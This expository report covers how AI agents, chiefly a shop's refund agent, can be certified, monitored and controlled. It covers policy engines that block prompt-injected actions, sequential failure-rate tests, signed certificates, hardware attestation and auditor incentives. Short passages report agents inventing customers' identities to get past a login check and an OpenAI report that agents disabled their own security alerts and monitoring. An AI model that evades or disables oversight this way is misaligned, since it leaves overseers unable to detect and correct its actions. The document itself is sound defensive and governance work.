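Google researchers have since built a system that writes new rules for each task (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, *Sapien*, 2026). A language model writes the rules from only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious email or web page cannot influence them. If the user writes "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the recent transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list, and only the amount shown. *MENTOR* (2026) also enforces the order of tool calls,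 and when it blocks one, it tells the agent which call has to come first.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely, then looking for any permitted sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. On a benchmark of short tasks, including banking, Sapien's rules blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, Sapien blocked 65% of 212 attacks and the list blocked 32%. Most of the remaining attacks worked through text that the agent was allowed to write. For example, a rule can ensure that a summary of job interviews goes to the right file, but not that it describes the candidates fairly.

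Sapien had little effect on how many tasks the agents finished, but it slowed them down. The average long task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. Writing the rules took an average of 148 seconds per long task, whereas each fixed check took less than a millisecond. For a refund desk, where the work is much the same every day, rules that someone writes once would be faster. They would also be easier to certify, because a certifier could read them in advance instead of having to assess the model that writes Sapien's rules.

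The share of bad actions blocked can be a misleading measure. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) found that checks intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and safely. In complex retail tasks, the agents almost never recovered after a block. They also invented customers' identities to get past the login check. Sapien's agents did better on long tasks, resolving 84% of blocked actions within one retry, but on short tasks only 17 of 54 blocked actions were followed by a permitted one.

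Blocking can also help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which blocking kept the agent from corrupting records it would have needed later in the task. A certificate for an agent with a policy engine should therefore state both the share of bad actions the engine stops and the share of tasks the agent completes safely with the engine in place.

### Keeping a certified failure rate under test

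Live data can also show whether a certified failure rate still holds. Suppose the refund agent is certified to fail in at most 0.1% of conversations, and the shop wants to know quickly if the true rate has reached 0.5%. The zero-failure bound for tests before deployment assumes a number of tests fixed in advance. A shop that checks the results every day and acts as soon as they look bad will get too many false alarms from a test designed for a single check.

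A sequential test avoids this problem. The shop keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every conversation:

- after a failure, multiply by 0.005/0.001 = 5
- after a success, multiply by 0.995/0.999 ≈ 0.996

Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome if the failure rate is 0.5%, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.1%. Failures therefore raise the score sharply and successes lower it slightly. The alarm goes off if the score reaches 20.

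If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 0.005 + 0.995 = 1

The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never borrows. The gambler's money stays at £1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. This result is called Ville's inequality. It means that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the shop looks and however long it continues. If the true rate is below 0.1%, the average multiplier is below 1 and a false alarm is even less likely. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the inequality in the same way to monitor control systems.

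To see how quickly the test detects a real problem, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. If the true rate is 0.5%, the logarithm of the score rises in an average conversation by

0.005 × ln 5 + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.999) ≈ 0.00406

The alarm requires a rise of ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes roughly 3.00/0.00406 ≈ 740 conversations. The actual average is nearer 890, because the score can reach 20 only by a fivefold jump, which usually takes it well above 20. Half of all alarms come within about 670 conversations. Three failures trigger the alarm if the third comes by conversation 459, and four trigger it if the fourth comes by conversation 861.

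Companies already use tests of this family to decide whether to release software, according to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026). However, this version can miss some violations because it compares 0.1% with only one other rate. If the agent fails in 0.2% of conversations, twice as often as its certificate allows, the score tends to fall and the alarm may never go off. The same is true of any rate up to about 0.25%.

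*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses this weakness and recommends averaging many scores, each testing a different higher rate. Singh tried both versions against an attacker who knew the rule and could see the current score. Over 24 tasks, the attacker caused an average of 12.0 violations with no monitor, 4.7 with the single-rate test and 3.8 with the averaged test. Part of the reduction came from the agent doing less work, because an alarm stopped it permanently and it attempted only about half of its tasks with the averaged test.

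All of these tests depend on someone detecting the failures. If the shop's staff notice only one failure in five, a true rate of 0.5% looks like 0.1%, and the alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever going off. The shop could instead have staff decide a random tenth of closed cases again and run the test only on those. It would then need 7,400 conversations to get 740 reviewed cases. Some failures are also discovered late, for example when a customer disputes a decision weeks afterwards. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which examines monitoring under such delays, notes that nobody had yet applied sequential methods to judging whether an organisation has enough evidence about its system.

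The 5% limit on false alarms also assumes that, while the certificate is true, the chance of failure in each conversation stays at or below 0.1%, whatever happened in earlier ones. A week of organised fraud could push that chance above 0.1% even if the average for the year does not exceed it. Real data often break such assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that detectors from the same statistical family raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasts, because the data did not meet their assumptions. It advises anyone who relies on such a guarantee to publish how often the alarm goes off on clean data.

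The test also takes longer to detect a new fault after a long good record. After 1,000 successes the score is about 0.018, and if the failure rate then jumps to 0.5%, the alarm will take about 1,730 more conversations. The shop can limit this delay by restarting the score every month and after every update, but each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Evidence before each irreversible action

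Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes governing only an agent's most consequential actions, without certifying the agent or monitoring its reasoning. Before the agent can do anything irreversible, independent sources must confirm that the necessary conditions hold. The proposal is based on how institutions treat doctors. To prescribe a controlled drug, a doctor needs a patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid registration, each from a separate authority.

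For the refund agent, the procedure would begin when the agent asks a central hub to refund a particular order. The hub issues a random identifier for that request and lists the evidence it needs. The agent then asks the order system to confirm the price, the warehouse to confirm that the goods came back, and the payment system to confirm that the order hasn't already been refunded. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't forge an answer or reuse one from another refund. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule to decide whether to make the payment, refusing by default. It records every decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

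The agent never has the power to pay, so the shop has less need to know how reliable the agent is. A fraudster might convince the agent that the goods are on their way, but could not convince the warehouse. Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept. Collecting several signed answers for every action would also be slow and expensive for routine work.

Path rules and independent evidence catch different failures.

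| Failure at the refund desk | Path rules | Independent evidence before each payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a customer's file to a stranger | Can stop it | Misses it, unless email also requires evidence |
| The agent pays for goods that never came back | Miss it if the agent's steps look normal | Stops it, if the warehouse's records are right |
| The agent pays a customer who returned an empty box | Miss it | Misses it, if the warehouse only scanned the label |
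| The agent refuses a valid refund | Miss it | Misses it |

Path rules depend on the agent's own records, which may not include the relevant fact about the world. Independent evidence supplies that fact, but only for actions that someone has classified as high-risk, and only if the source is honest and accurate. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent could reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that each meet the requirements. A path rule might detect that pattern if someone had described it in advance.

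Neither approach protects a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, because a refusal involves no payment to check. Staff would find these refusals only in the sample of cases they decide again for the sequential test.

The comparison with doctors also supports certification more than Salfeld-Nebgen's title suggests. A doctor's registration is a certificate about the person, and institutions require it because they cannot check every judgement a doctor makes. Independent evidence can settle nearly everything that matters about a refund, but much less about whether an applicant would be good at a job, so a screening agent's general reliability matters more. Even at the refund desk, someone would have to certify the hub, its rules and its sources of evidence. The shop would probably do best to demand independent evidence for payments, use path rules for everything else, and test the failure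 rate on a sample of both payments and refusals.

### Alerts, logs and the power to stop an agent

A monitor that refers decisions to people works only if they have time to make them. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which general-purpose monitoring rules caught 70% of successful attacks but also fired on 29% of harmless runs. If the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and two of them are attacks, rules like these would produce about 585 false alarms and one or two real ones. At three minutes each, the alerts would take 29 hours of staff time a day, and staff would soon start dismissing them unread.

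Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule for a while without letting it block anything, to see how often it fires. They also warn that a company could send every action to a human reviewer, which would technically meet the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight but defeat its purpose. The company should send people only the cases that need a decision, along with the steps that led to them. Customer-service staff can judge a doubtful refund, while a suspected attack should go to the security team. Neither group should report to a manager whose targets depend on keeping the agent running.

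Whoever is on duty should be able to stop the agent immediately without asking permission, because wrongly stopping it at a refund desk delays claims by a few hours, while a wrongful payment may be unrecoverable. Restarting it should require a second person, and also the certifier's agreement if the certificate is suspended. The shop also has to decide what happens if the policy engine breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues say the agent must stop in that case wherever regulations require guarantees. The shop would then need enough trained staff to take over the open claims.

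The logs create a privacy problem because they contain the same sensitive data that the monitor is supposed to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping one set of logs with the scores, decisions and rule versions, which auditors could read freely, and another with the content of messages and files, which only people investigating an incident could open. The shop would normally keep both, but it should continuously send the certifier a copy of the first set so that it cannot quietly edit the record after a failure. Signatures on the entries would make such edits easier to detect.

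The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart let a business log personal data if it has a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. The business may collect only what that purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary, and customers can ask for a copy of their data. A business therefore can't justify storing every conversation forever because an auditor might want it someday. A fixed retention period, with an exception for cases under investigation, would be easier to defend.

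The logs also show which employee approved each refund and how long they took. If the shop uses them to assess its staff, it is monitoring workers, which data protection law also covers. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their conduct or performance. The shop also has a practical reason to limit this use, because reviewers who know they are judged on speed will approve more cases without reading them.

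ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, one agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team and another removed a monitoring integration. OpenAI said both agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission. A monitor therefore has to be independent of the agent it watches. The agent's account should have no permission to change the monitor, its rules, its alerts or its logs, and anyone who asks the agent to work on that software should need the security team's approval. The monitor should also send a test alert at regular intervals, so that the team notices a missing alert if a person or an agent has switched the monitor off.

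## Certificates that other computers can check

When the refund agent asks the bank to make a payment, the bank's computer has a fraction of a second to decide whether to trust the request. It can't read an audit report in that time, and the monitor and its logs belong to the shop, but it can check a digital certificate, a short file in a standard format that a certifier has signed. Web browsers check a similar certificate whenever they open a secure website.

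### Signatures, chains and revocation

A certifier that issues digital certificates has a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign the refund agent's certificate, the certifier's software runs the certificate's text through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The software then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and the bank uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If someone has changed the refund limit in the certificate from £200 to £2,000, the check fails.

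The certificate also contains a public key for the agent itself. The bank sends the agent a random number, and the agent signs it with its private key. A fraudster who has only copied the certificate can't produce that signature. This partly answers Chan and colleagues' question of how to confirm that a certificate belongs to the agent instance presenting it. But if a thousand instances share one key, the bank learns only that it is dealing with one of them, so each instance also needs its own agent ID.

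The bank may never have heard of the certifier, so it keeps a short list of organisations it trusts, known as roots, and follows a chain of signatures back to one of them. For example, an accreditor on the list might have signed the certifier's certificate, and the certifier might have signed the agent's. The chain shows who vouched for whom, but not whether they checked anything before signing. Valid signatures on TRUSTe's privacy seals would not have shown whether TRUSTe had done the checks behind them.

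Every certificate has an expiry date. A certifier can't recall copies of a certificate, so to end one sooner it publishes a list of revoked certificates or answers queries about them. A bank that relies on a saved copy of the list may miss a recent revocation. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, requires computers to refuse sensitive requests when their information about a certificate's status is too old. A certifier could instead issue certificates that last one day and stop renewing them when something goes wrong. This is simpler, but a faulty payment agent can do a lot of damage in a day, and a breakdown at the certifier would eventually stop every agent it had certified.

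### A certificate tied to a list of tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that, unlike an ordinary digital certificate, becomes invalid when its holder gains a new tool. It names the agent's model and contains a hash of the agent's tool list, including each tool's version and permissions. If the shop gives its refund agent a web browser, the hash of the new list no longer matches the one in the certificate, and the agent loses access until a responsible person or organisation authorises the change.

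The computer receiving a request makes four checks and refuses it if any fails. It follows the chain of signatures to a trusted root. It hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the certificate. It checks that the request is within the agent's limits, such as how sensitive a system it may use. It also checks that nobody has revoked the certificate. An agent may issue certificates to agents that work for it, but can't give them more power than it has.

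The second check depends on receiving the real tool list. A dishonest operator could present the certified list while running additional tools, unless independent software or hardware reports what is installed. For an open-source tool, the hash includes the code, but for a closed one it includes only the public description, so a supplier can change how a closed tool works without changing the hash. A tool list is also a poor guide to what an agent can do if it can write and run its own programs. Memory is deliberately left out because it changes with every conversation, so an agent that had learned from its ratings to grant unreasonable refunds, as in Shao and colleagues' simulation, would still match its certificate.

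Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 new signatures a year. Computers can produce these almost instantly, but no certifier could review 520 updates with much care. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and cover a range of tool versions. These would keep the agent running but let through many of the small changes that the hash was meant to catch.

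### Replaying decisions and keeping a ledger

Even if the tool list matches, the shop might have replaced the model named on the agent's certificate with a cheaper one. Zhou's replay check runs the named model on the recorded input and compares its output with the agent's. The sender signs a hash of the input, so the agent can't substitute a different input afterwards.

This works well only for models that give nearly the same answer each time. Zhou tested nine models, set to be as predictable as possible, and measured the share of characters that matched between repeated answers. The average was 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 17% for Kimi K2.5. Answers from different models matched 11% on average. For prose, Zhou suggests a pass mark of 10%, below that average, so a substituted model could often pass.

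Zhou also calculates what a run of successful replays shows, using the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If 50 randomly chosen replays all match, the certifier can be 99% confident that the model in use differs noticeably from the named one on no more than about 9% of inputs. But if the right model passes each replay only 90% of the time, its chance of passing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the certifier would nearly always accuse an honest shop. In a separate experiment, Zhou trained hidden faults into three small open-weight models, and replay caught about 99% of the altered models. The training had also changed the models' ordinary answers, and Zhou warns that subtler alterations might not change them.

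The last part of the design is a ledger of the agent's dealings with people and other agents. Each entry records the time, the two parties, and hashes of the input and output, and both parties sign it. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next. If a customer disputes a refund, the shop can produce the original messages and an investigator can check them against the hashes.

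Zhou's version relies on a single operator to include every entry. It also protects short, predictable messages poorly. The ledger stores plain hashes in place of messages, so someone who suspects that an entry reads "refund order" followed by a five-digit number can hash all 100,000 possibilities and look for a match.

In a test with five agents making seven tool calls, certificates and ledger entries added about 10 milliseconds to a task that took a minute. That doesn't include replays, which take at least as much computing as the original work. The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged, including an added tool, a swapped model and an altered ledger, while a standard login system detected none. The design was built to stop these attacks. If an attacker plants false information in a web page that the agent reads, the ledger can only help to trace it afterwards. The system raised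 no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.3%.

### Attestation and TRACE

Secure hardware offers stronger evidence of what an operator is running. Some processors can run software in a protected area of encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't read. When the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. This signed evidence is called an attestation. A verifier compares the measurement with the expected one and reports to the bank whether they match.

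TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open standard for turning such evidence into a portable record. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that the security company OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to it. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (2026) describes itself, AMD and Intel as founding collaborators and Microsoft as a supporter.

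The documentation for TRACE includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. Its main contents are these.

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Agent and time | The agent's identifier and when the record was made |
| Model | Developer, name, version and a hash of the model's weights |
| Hardware | Type of secure processor and the measurement of the software |
| Policy | A hash of the rules in force and whether the system was enforcing them |
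| Data | How sensitive the data was |
| Tools | The number of tool calls and a hash of the transcript |
| Build | Where the software came from |
| Verdict | The verifier's name and its conclusion |

Software in the protected area signs the record, and the chip's attestation shows that the signing key belongs there. The record can also have an entry in a public registry, which makes it harder to replace later. An auditor can check the signatures without contacting the issuer. But the record contains only hashes of the rules and the tool calls, so an auditor needs the originals from the operator to judge whether the rules were good.

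A shop that rents its model from a developer can't hash the weights because it never sees them. The shop can prove which software sent requests to the developer, but to prove which model answered, it would need the developer to run the model on secure hardware too and attest to it.

Mboizi (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a TRACE record doesn't prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal. The record doesn't include the model's reasoning. TRACE also doesn't protect the hardware against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Anyone who relies on a record must trust the chipmaker, and two of the chipmakers whose hardware TRACE supports helped develop the standard.

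The first version is a preview that may change in ways that break existing software. Its software library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of how many agents use it. The arrangements for developing it are also unsettled. The Linux Foundation first announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition.

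### A bad refund with perfect evidence

Suppose a customer sends the refund agent a forged photograph of a broken lamp, and the agent pays out £180. The agent's certificate is valid and its tool list matches. The TRACE record shows the approved model running on secure hardware with the £200 limit enforced, and the ledger holds a correct hash of the forged photograph. If an investigator replays the decision, the same model processes the same photograph and approves the refund again, so the replay check passes too. The shop has lost £180 even though the certificate and records are all genuine.

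Such evidence proves which configuration ran, but not that it behaved well. *AI Identity* says credentials in general have this limit, because a model can respond differently even to identical inputs.

Attestation is still valuable, because test results are of little use if nobody knows whether the tested version is the one running. If a certifier has found that a configuration accepts 3% of forged photographs, attestation lets the bank apply that figure to the agent it is dealing with. It would also have exposed a shop that switched to a cheaper model the day after its quarterly AIUC-1 test. After an incident, investigators could use it to establish which controls were on without relying on the operator's word.

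### Suspension and unfinished work

Besides expiring, a certificate may need to change status several times. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes provisional certification, full certification, review, suspension and revocation as formal states, but leaves the rules for moving between them to future research. For the refund agent, those rules might work like this.

| State | Reason | Who decides refunds |
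|---|---|---|
| Provisional | The agent has passed its tests but has little record in use | The agent proposes, staff approve |
| Full | Its record in use is good | The agent, within its limits |
| Under review | An alarm has gone off or something has changed | The agent proposes, staff approve |
| Suspended | The certifier has found a fault that the shop may be able to fix | Staff |
| Revoked | The fault is grave or the shop gave false evidence | Staff, until another agent is certified |

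Revocation should not erase an agent's record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping retired agents on file so that investigators can find out who did what. Reinstating a suspended agent also needs a clear basis. Under *OpenAgenet*, the directories that help agents find one another may not restore an agent on their own authority.

*From Logic Monopoly* proposes that designers prove two properties of any such system. An agent that works properly must always be able to regain full certification once its fault is fixed, and a revoked agent must never be able to enter a new contract. Software can enforce the second property, but the first depends on whether the certifier has staff to do the retest.

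Work that the agent has already started is a harder problem. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, requires revocation to stop new work and to define what happens to operations under way, but doesn't prescribe what should happen to them. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives each of an agent's tasks a formal contract, which can end in fulfilment, violation, expiry or cancellation from outside, but can't be paused. If a certifier suspended the agent for a weekend, the other party would have to cancel the contract or let its deadline run.

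Suppose the certifier suspends the refund agent because of a fault while it has 60 open claims. Of these, 45 are waiting for goods or information, 12 have approval but no payment yet, and three have payments in progress. Staff should take over the 57 claims with no payment in progress and decide the 12 approved ones again, since the fault may have affected them. The payment system should finish the three payments or reverse them completely, because stopping halfway might leave the shop unsure whether the customer has the money. If the certifier suspends the agent because of a stolen key, though, everything should stop at once. The certifier should therefore include the reason in the suspension notice, in a form that other computers can read.

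The customers' rights don't depend on the agent's certificate, so the shop's legal deadlines keep running over the weekend. Contracts between businesses are more difficult. If a travel agent's software has its certificate suspended after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, the customer may have a flight and nowhere to stay. *From Logic Monopoly* suggests tools for related problems, including transferring a contract to an updated agent with everyone's consent, resuming from a saved checkpoint, and compensating the other parties for lost work. Getting everyone's consent on a Friday evening is unrealistic, so a contract should name a substitute, human or software, from the start.

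### Access for certified agents

Certificates could govern agents without new laws if the services agents need refused uncertified agents. A payment network might reject their transactions, as Visa does with shopping agents that lack its approval, and a website might block them or limit how many pages they can open. IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), a draft specification for attestation, gives the example of a company's agent that must prove which model it runs and how long it keeps data before using a protected service. Services can also give agents different levels of access. In Zhou's design, an agent whose decisions nobody can replay loses access to the most sensitive systems that comparable agents can use.

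Refusing access takes effect immediately and at the point where harm would occur, but it works only if the service can detect agents. An agent that logs in with its user's password and clicks through the ordinary website may look like a person. Strict conditions could lead more agents to do this.

Such certificates would also give platforms a reason to exclude competitors. *Delegation Rights* examines who should decide whether a user's agent may operate the user's account. A platform may have good grounds to refuse, such as fraud or overloaded servers, but it may also want customers to keep seeing its advertisements. It can use the same technical block for either purpose. In the paper's model, users and agent developers invest in making an agent work with a platform, and then users, developers and the platform bargain over the gains.

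A simplified example with invented figures illustrates the argument. An agent would create £120 of value, but the user and developer must first spend £90 adapting it to the platform. It would also cause £50 of harm to the platform and its other customers unless safeguards costing another £20 were added. The model divides the gains according to each party's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join.

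If the platform can veto the agent, all three parties are needed, so each gets a third. The user and developer would spend £90 and receive only £80 between them, so they never start. If the user has an unconditional right to use the agent, the platform can't demand a share. The user and developer then make £30, but they have no reason to pay for safeguards, and the others lose £50. Under what *Delegation Rights* calls certified delegation, the agent gets access only if it has the safeguards, and the platform can't refuse it just because it is automated.

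| Who controls access | Gain to user and developer | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| The user | £30 | £50 | −£20 |
| Certification | £10 | £0 | £10 |

Certification thus limits the platform as well as the agent. The certified agent must have the user's explicit permission, which the user can withdraw. It must also keep auditable records, respect limits on traffic and use no more data than it needs. It gains no right to copy the site's contents or bypass the site's security. The platform can still shut out an agent that fails the standard.

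In the model in *Delegation Rights*, platform control does better than this arrangement where privacy or the safety of other users matters most, for example on a social network where one person's messages contain other people's secrets. The arrangement's advantage elsewhere also depends on an honest and affordable certifier. In the example above, a certification fee of more than £10 would make the user and developer give up. The paper's simulations illustrate the theory and don't estimate the effects of any real dispute.

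### Gatekeepers and privacy

Whoever controls the list of trusted roots has much of the power that certified delegation is supposed to take from platforms. A payment network that accepts only its own certificates can charge what it likes, favour its partners' agents, or take months to approve a rival's. Technical requirements can also exclude agents. The first version of TRACE supports only a few kinds of secure processor, so if websites required its records, they would shut out someone running an open-source agent on an old laptop, however well the agent behaved. Services that require certificates should accept several independent certifiers, publish their conditions, and give a reason for each refusal, which the developer can challenge before a third party.

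A competitor can also learn how a business works from the full tool list in an agent's certificate. Zhou's optional version uses signatures that let an agent prove a single fact, such as that its model is on an approved list, while hiding the rest. Checking such a proof takes about 14 milliseconds, roughly 140 times as long as checking an ordinary certificate but still negligible for a refund.

Patterns of use are harder to hide. If a personal shopping agent shows every website the same identifier, the websites can combine their records and track its owner across the web more reliably than with cookies. If each website asks the certifier whether the certificate is still valid, the certifier can compile the same history. Websites can avoid this by downloading a complete list of revoked certificates, but the list may be out of date. For purchases, a different identifier for each shop and a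 revocation list updated every hour would be a reasonable compromise. A bank has a better case for checking the certificate with the certifier at each large payment, since it already knows its customer.

### Standards under development

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. *AI Identity* found in April that the concept paper set out five areas of work but gave no guidance on implementing them. It judged that existing standards can reliably identify a running program, but that none covers an agent's whole life from registration to retirement. The weakest area is delegation through several agents, where the last one acts on authority that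 a person gave to the first.

Other bodies are working on parts of the problem. Besides its draft on attesting an agent's model, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, a draft on linking a signed record of an agent's actions to evidence from the hardware it ran on. Both drafts are proposals and may never become standards. In June the Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation to write shared specifications for assessing AI systems. Under its approach, a company that builds on someone else's model could reuse the evidence about that model and assess only its own part. This would save work, but the finished agent would still need its own tests because a harness can greatly change a model's behaviour.

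The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, joined these efforts in July with a focus group. ITU focus groups do preparatory work and can't adopt standards, so any proposals would have to go through one of the ITU's study groups. *AI Identity* reports that vendors already sell agent credentials in incompatible formats with different trusted roots. A shop whose agent deals with several banks may therefore need several certificates for that agent, and the certifier would have to revoke them all at once if it withdrew its approval.

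## Whether auditors paid by the audited tell the truth

A digital signature can show who issued an agent's certificate, but not whether the auditor reported what it found. Under many schemes, including AIUC-1, the company that wants the certificate chooses its auditor, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. The best evidence of how much this conflict of interest matters comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed the auditors' incentives and had independent engineers repeat their measurements.

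### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

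In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the reform, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat readings back-checks. In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

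Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of ordinary plants. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of ordinary plants as within the limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. The auditors' particle readings also clustered just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

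| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-checks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the reform | 39% | 14% |

A reading just below the limit is easy to invent and attracts less attention than a very low one. Auditors under the reform still reported too many of these readings, but false reports of compliance across all pollutants fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%.

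Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the others. The improvement therefore did not depend on more honest firms joining the scheme. Accrediting reputable auditors may not be enough, because a firm's honesty can depend on the terms of the job.

The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Extreme readings at a few ordinary plants account for part of this difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

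The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. These plants also had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 1.5 times over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Honest reports on a refund agent would similarly do little good if neither the certifier nor the bank ever restricted an agent because of them.

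### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool and the back-checks, because every plant under the reform received all three and the sample was too small to test them one by one. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked their work. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more business. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

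The accuracy bonus started a year later than the other reforms, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, against the trend, with no similar jump at ordinary plants. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change at the start of the second year could be responsible. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. At ordinary plants, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check.

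A certifier that copies only one part of the reform therefore has no reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports. The full package appeared to be worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but their estimate includes only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The reform also did not make more plants submit audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of the reformed plants filed none.

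### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can go wrong when companies decide for themselves whether they need an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion has had to get an independent audit every year, post it on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still hires the auditor.

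The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and combinations of the two. It calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a screening agent shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb used in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and comply without changing the tool. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good candidates, since an agent that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.

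Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same screening agent, the one that interviews whoever ranks highest needs an audit, while one that gives the agent's score the same weight as a test and a recruiter's opinion may not. An outsider can't tell which employer needs an audit without knowing how each makes its decisions.

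For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posing as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These low counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many used a covered tool. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did. An employer with a covered tool might also have been waiting for an auditor, sent its notices by email, or posted its audit where the students didn't find it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit isn't evidence of either compliance or a violation.

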